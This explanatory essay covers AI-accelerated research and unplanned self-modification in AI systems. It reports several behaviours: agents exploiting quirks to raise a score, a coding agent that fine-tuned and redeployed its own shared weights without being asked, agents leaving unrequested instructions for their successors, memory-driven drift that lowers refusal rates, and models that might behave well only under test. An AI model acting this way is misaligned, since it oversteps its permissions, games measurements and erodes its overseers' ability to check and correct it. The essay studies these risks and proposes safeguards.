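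Other tests had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found large differences between models in how well they chose and ran training experiments, but none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, reports that Fable 5 improved a record-setting recipe for training an image classifier, where two earlier models had failed. In a much larger study, 936 agents each led a research project on a theme people had chosen. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers, though the agents scored higher for rigour. Running the agents' code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

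Agents do much better when a score defines success, but the score may not measure what people want. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looking for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. But when Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, a model it had released, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had tended to exploit quirks of the small models they worked with.

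### A loop that runs through a laboratory

AI is already speeding up AI research, even though models are poor at inventing learning methods on their own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and that share is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

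This is consistent with Epoch AI's result, because Epoch AI asked a model to complete a whole project alone, whereas METR heard that AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers with theirs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of that company. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but they succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

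A laboratory can get feedback from benchmarks, millions of users and experienced researchers who notice when a result looks too good. Even so, METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher, doubts that progress on measurable tasks will carry over smoothly to other work. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

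According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this. The loop in which AI helps build better AI could therefore speed up further, but a deployed copy of Claude would not improve as a result. The gains would arrive only when Anthropic replaced it with a new model.

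Training the replacement takes time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) tries to account for this delay in a future where AI does all AI research and better software makes the AI researchers better. Without retraining, software might have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining raises this to six, because one doubling goes into shortening the training runs.

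Retraining causes a longer delay if full automation arrives suddenly while a training run still takes 100 days. In a simple model of that case, software improves without limit after about 5 months if each advance takes effect immediately, and after about 16 months if each one needs a new training run. Real progress would reach some limit first, and the note's conclusions are explicitly tentative. But the comparison shows roughly how much time safe weight updates could save a laboratory that already had good feedback.

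## Whether self-modification could arise without being designed

Forethought assumes in its calculation that a laboratory wants its AI to improve and organises the work. People also designed the other loops described so far, including the sessions in which Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own weights. A deployed agent might still change itself without anyone planning it, for instance by editing a stored file because that is the quickest way to finish a job. Such changes would add up to lasting improvement only if several conditions held at once.

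### Five conditions

A single spontaneous change requires only something lasting that the system can write to, and an occasion to write to it. Improvement that continues without a designer requires five things together:

1. Write access: the system can change something that lasts beyond the session.
2. Occasion: its ordinary work gives it a reason to make a change nobody asked for.
3. Benefit: some of the changes it is likely to make are helpful.
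4. Selection: something keeps the helpful changes and drops the harmful ones.
5. Spread: later sessions or other copies use what it kept.

If one of these is missing, the process stalls. For example, an agent may write good notes in a folder that no later session opens, or it may load every note it ever wrote, including the wrong ones, because nothing removes them.

| Condition | Hosted chat model | Coding agent with lasting notes | Open-weight agent that can reach its own weights |
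|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | A user's saved memories | Notes, scripts, sometimes its configuration | All of these and the weights |
| Occasion | Rare | Frequent, whenever an error recurs | A fault that seems to lie in the model |
| Benefit | Small, mostly facts about the user | Common, but specific to the project | Possible, though training can damage old abilities |
| Selection | Users delete some memories | Tests check the code, but rarely the notes | Whatever tests the agent decides to run |
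| Spread | One user's later chats | Later sessions on the project | Every program that loads the model |

A hosted chat model is the least able to modify itself. Users can't change Claude's weights, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out, and Claude can't change them in an ordinary chat either. It may save a memory, but a good habit it picks up with one person won't carry over to its chats with others unless someone copies it.

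The coding agent can write freely, but selection is its weak point because people may never trace a wrong invoice back to a note written months earlier. The open-weight agent has the most scope to modify itself, because whoever runs the model, or an agent with permission to write to the weights file, can change the weights.

### Retraining during a routine repair

In September 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that an agent had modified itself without being designed to. Its report, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, describes a system in which one copy of an open-weight model ran an application for users and another copy worked as the coding agent that maintained the application. Both copies loaded the same weights. The model was one of Alibaba's Qwen series, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

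The application had to translate plain requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented. It scored 0% on test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the system handled their queries. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model, but Irregular mentioned none of this in the instruction. The agent decided that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version. Later sessions of the agent would therefore run on weights that an earlier session had changed.

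This counts as spontaneous self-modification, because people asked for a result and the agent chose a method that none of them had named. But it is close to the doubtful case of the engineer who writes "do whatever makes you faster", because Irregular had made the training tools available and picked a fault that retraining might fix. This setup strongly affected how often agents proposed fine-tuning. They proposed it more often when they had the tools and the weights, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models sometimes proposed it when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

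The retraining also had side effects. Irregular had planted six invented values in the training material, and the new model could repeat three of them, including a fake home address, without access to the source. In another test, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned.

The agent had write access, an occasion to change the model and a way to spread the change, but learning kelp adapted the model to only one task. Selection was also weak, because a score on kelp queries doesn't measure whether the model got worse at mathematics, and any such loss would reach every program that used the model as quickly as the gain did. For improvement to continue, each retrained version would also have to be better at making the next repair, which is a much stronger result than one successful replacement. TechRadar reports that Irregular expects real agents to find similar workarounds as they improve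 and more firms deploy them.

### Text that people and agents copy

Like a shared notes file, a prompt or a persona (a character that a model takes on) can evolve without any agent intending to change itself. People and agents edit the text as they pass it on, and some versions are copied more than others. A model that reads one of these versions and follows it inherits the behaviour that goes with it.

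Models don't always follow inherited text. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some agents in training had left unrequested instructions for the copies continuing their work. It also reports that one copy apparently ignored its predecessor's attempt to pass on an independent persona, while another copy obeyed its predecessor.

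Agents with memory also select among their own past actions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store episodes with good ratings and later retrieve the ones most similar to a new task. An action that worked under particular conditions can then become a general habit. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) raises a related problem with saved skills. Tests usually measure whether a skill is useful to reuse, not whether it is safe on a later task.

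Whether copying favours ability depends on what gets copied. Let z be the number of points by which a prompt improves a model's work, and w the number of copies people make of it. If the copies are exact and replace the originals, the average of z changes by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if the more useful prompts tend to get more copies, and negative if they tend to get fewer. Evolutionary biologists use this formula as part of the Price equation. Suppose three prompts start out equally common, with invented numbers:

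| Prompt | Improvement in points | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| A, a dull checklist | 10 | 1 |
| B, a few tips | 2 | 2 |
| C, a charming persona | 0 | 6 |

The average improvement starts at 4 points. After one round of copying, C makes up six of the nine prompts and the average falls to about 1.6. If A had received six copies and C one, the average would have risen to 7.1. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but it favours usefulness only in the second.

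A scaffold that chooses which notes to keep by their test scores makes the covariance positive, but somebody has to design it. Without one, people copy what they like, what they happen to see and what seems to work for them. This copying somewhat favours general prompts, because a prompt that helps with both contracts and code has more potential users than one that helps only with contracts. But the model's weights stay fixed, so even an excellent prompt has the same limits as notes and playbooks.

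### Output that enters later training data

The other undesigned route does affect the weights of later models. People publish what models write, companies collect text from the web, and later models train on some of it. A later model inherits a tendency to write similar things this way, but not the earlier model's weights. Outputs vary from one sample to the next, and people select among them when they decide what to publish and share. Companies select again when they filter their training data.

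This selection partly favours ability, because programmers are more likely to publish code that runs and filters can remove nonsense. But a popular persona or a catchy phrase can spread through published text without making any model more capable.

The route is also slow, and any one text usually has little effect. A million pages about a persona, at 1,000 tokens each, would make up one part in 15,000 of a training set the size of Llama 3's. A model might learn to imitate the persona from those pages, but its general ability would hardly change. A company that released a new model every four months would produce only 30 generations in ten years. It would also choose the data and test each model before release, so people could interrupt the process at every step.

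Models that train themselves can still acquire traits that no one planned. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on tasks they invented themselves, including those from Absolute Zero. All the models became less safe on standard tests. In longer runs with two of them, safety fell gradually during training, and this kind of decline occurred even without openly harmful material in the data. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

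Catastrophic forgetting may explain much of this, because nothing in the coding tasks rewarded the model for continuing to refuse. Absolute Zero also trains a model intensively on its own attempts, whereas ordinary web data contains a much smaller share of any one model's output, so the effect of training on web data could be far weaker.

### Self-replicating programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that a person had written to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, showed that evolution can start without one. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language with only ten instructions. In each round the computer did the following:

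1. Pick pairs of programs at random.
2. Join the two programs in each pair end to end.
3. Run the result for a limited number of steps, during which either half can overwrite the other.
4. Separate the halves and put them back.

In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-replicating programs took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds, although no program was given a task or a score. One replicator was a palindrome, so it worked even though it copied itself in reverse. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation. Only three occurred in 1,000 runs of 128 rounds, so the replicators usually weren't there from the start. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

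Some of the same Google researchers later questioned that explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could spot the first replicator before it spread. The original process produced one after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 if about half the bytes were instructions. Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though a replicator could not take over without it.

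Replicators appear easily when a short program can copy itself. One in 29 million random programs can do so, which is about the chance of guessing 25 coin tosses in a row. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write needed 60 bytes. No replicators arose in billions of executions, and none arose in a variant that needed only 25 bytes, so length may not be the whole explanation.

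A deployed language model can write a file-copying program in seconds, so it doesn't depend on luck as the experiment did. But it often lacks permission to make copies, whereas every program in the experiment could overwrite its partner. Copying a model is also much harder than copying 64 bytes. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and needs expensive hardware to run, while a page of notes takes a few kilobytes. If anything around language models evolves in this way, it is more likely to be notes and prompts than whole models.

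The experiment also selected only for copying and survival. In a version that used another language, Forth, many replicators began with a long stretch of code that did nothing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this code protected the replicators, because the computer started running code at random places and a replicator would usually fail if started partway through. The extra code helped the replicators spread but gave them no other ability. More complex behaviour appeared after replication began, but selection would have favoured an ability such as arithmetic only if it helped a program make copies.

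### Behaviour that drifts with experience

Agents built to learn from experience provide more direct evidence of unplanned change. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where this learning has unintended, harmful results. They had a coding agent with 480 billion weights practise on SWE-bench for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts. In a separate test, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this practice, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. Telling it to treat memories as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

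The agent's weights never changed, so deleting the strategies should restore its original behaviour. Any long block of coding advice might make a model more likely to write code, regardless of who wrote the advice. Comparing the agent's strategies with human advice of the same length would help to test this possibility.

Another experiment ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and checked its safety every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That single episode stayed in its memory, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The mechanism is clear, but the exact timing is uncertain because each check had only ten questions.

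Selection can also have this effect when it acts on the scaffold. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way to arrange several calls to a model on coding problems. The arrangement it selected generated three answers and combined them. With this seemingly harmless change, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step tended to prefer more detailed answers.

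Later studies found similar drift. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored memories only from harmless tasks but still became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Most of this change happened early, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

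*SEABench* (2026) reports that agents which had learned from experience failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching agents without that experience failed none. The zero probably reflects how the tests were chosen, since the benchmark is designed to find cases where learning leads to a failure. Across all 3,435 attempts, agents with experience failed 32% of the time and those without it 24%. This smaller difference is probably a better guide to the overall effect.

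Nobody yet knows how common such drift is in normal use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that harmful transfer and successful attacks don't show how often it happens. It recommends giving agents only harmless experiences, repeating the same safety tests, and recording which changes the system kept and which it rejected. It also cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a system that evolves continuously in complete isolation can't keep its safety unchanged.

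In all these studies, people designed the learning process but not the direction it took. The unplanned changes made agents less safe or better at earning a rating, and none looked like growing general ability. But the researchers were mostly looking for harm, so they might have missed general gains. The wider literature doesn't report them either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews systems built to improve themselves. Wen finds that some keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones, but concludes that existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Such improvement seems unlikely to arise soon without being designed, since even systems built for it haven't clearly achieved it.

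### Tests that go out of date

Small unplanned changes can still matter for safety because they can put a model's pre-release tests out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how ordinary learning from users could cause this.

Suppose a coding assistant refuses to explain a security flaw, and the user replies that they test systems for a living. If 95 out of 100 such users are honest, a model that learns from user satisfaction will usually be rewarded for giving the explanation. It will then refuse less often, including when the five who are lying ask. This can happen without anyone attacking the model or intending the change. The model's safety training could also erode through catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new things degrades what a model learned earlier.

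Testing the model continuously would help, but the model might learn from the tests and behave well only when it recognises one. Evaluators could reduce this risk by pausing learning during tests and keeping test conversations out of the training data.

Companies can also collect experience from deployment and use it to train a new version, which they test before release, as Cursor does with Composer. Each version stays fixed while it is in use. Learning in deployment therefore need not make testing impossible, although a five-hour cycle leaves experts little time to probe each version for dangerous abilities.

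Small changes can also add up. An update every five hours makes 144 updates in 30 days. If each one lowered a model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would fall by more than 14 points in a month. A test with 400 requests has a margin of error of about two points when the rate is near 95%, so it couldn't detect the drop from a single update. Testers therefore need to compare each version with the one that passed the full evaluation, as well as with the version before it.

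The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a limit of this kind, with a new evaluation whenever a model drifts too far from its tested state. It also suggests logging what a model learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that encode safe behaviour, and giving regulators continuous access. Researchers might check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, but the tools for this are immature.

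A company that wants to avoid a review has a reason to keep updates out of its logs. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) describes six ways to hide updates and a countermeasure for each. Nagaraj proposes adding a log entry whenever a model's behaviour has changed by a set amount, measured by KL divergence, but concludes that logs can't replace periodic inspections.

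For agents that can access their own weights, Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify the model and who evaluates and approves the result. An agent could then be allowed to train a new version but not to deploy it. Fan and colleagues also want a person to approve every model that has edited itself, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

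A developer can't impose these checks on an open-weight model once other people are running it, but can test likely changes in advance. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before releasing its gpt-oss models, the company trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and then assessed them. Those versions did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. Few developers seem to go this far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all the evaluation standards they propose, while most met none. Even thorough testing covers only the changes its designers thought to try, and an agent repairing a query tool could change the model in some other way.
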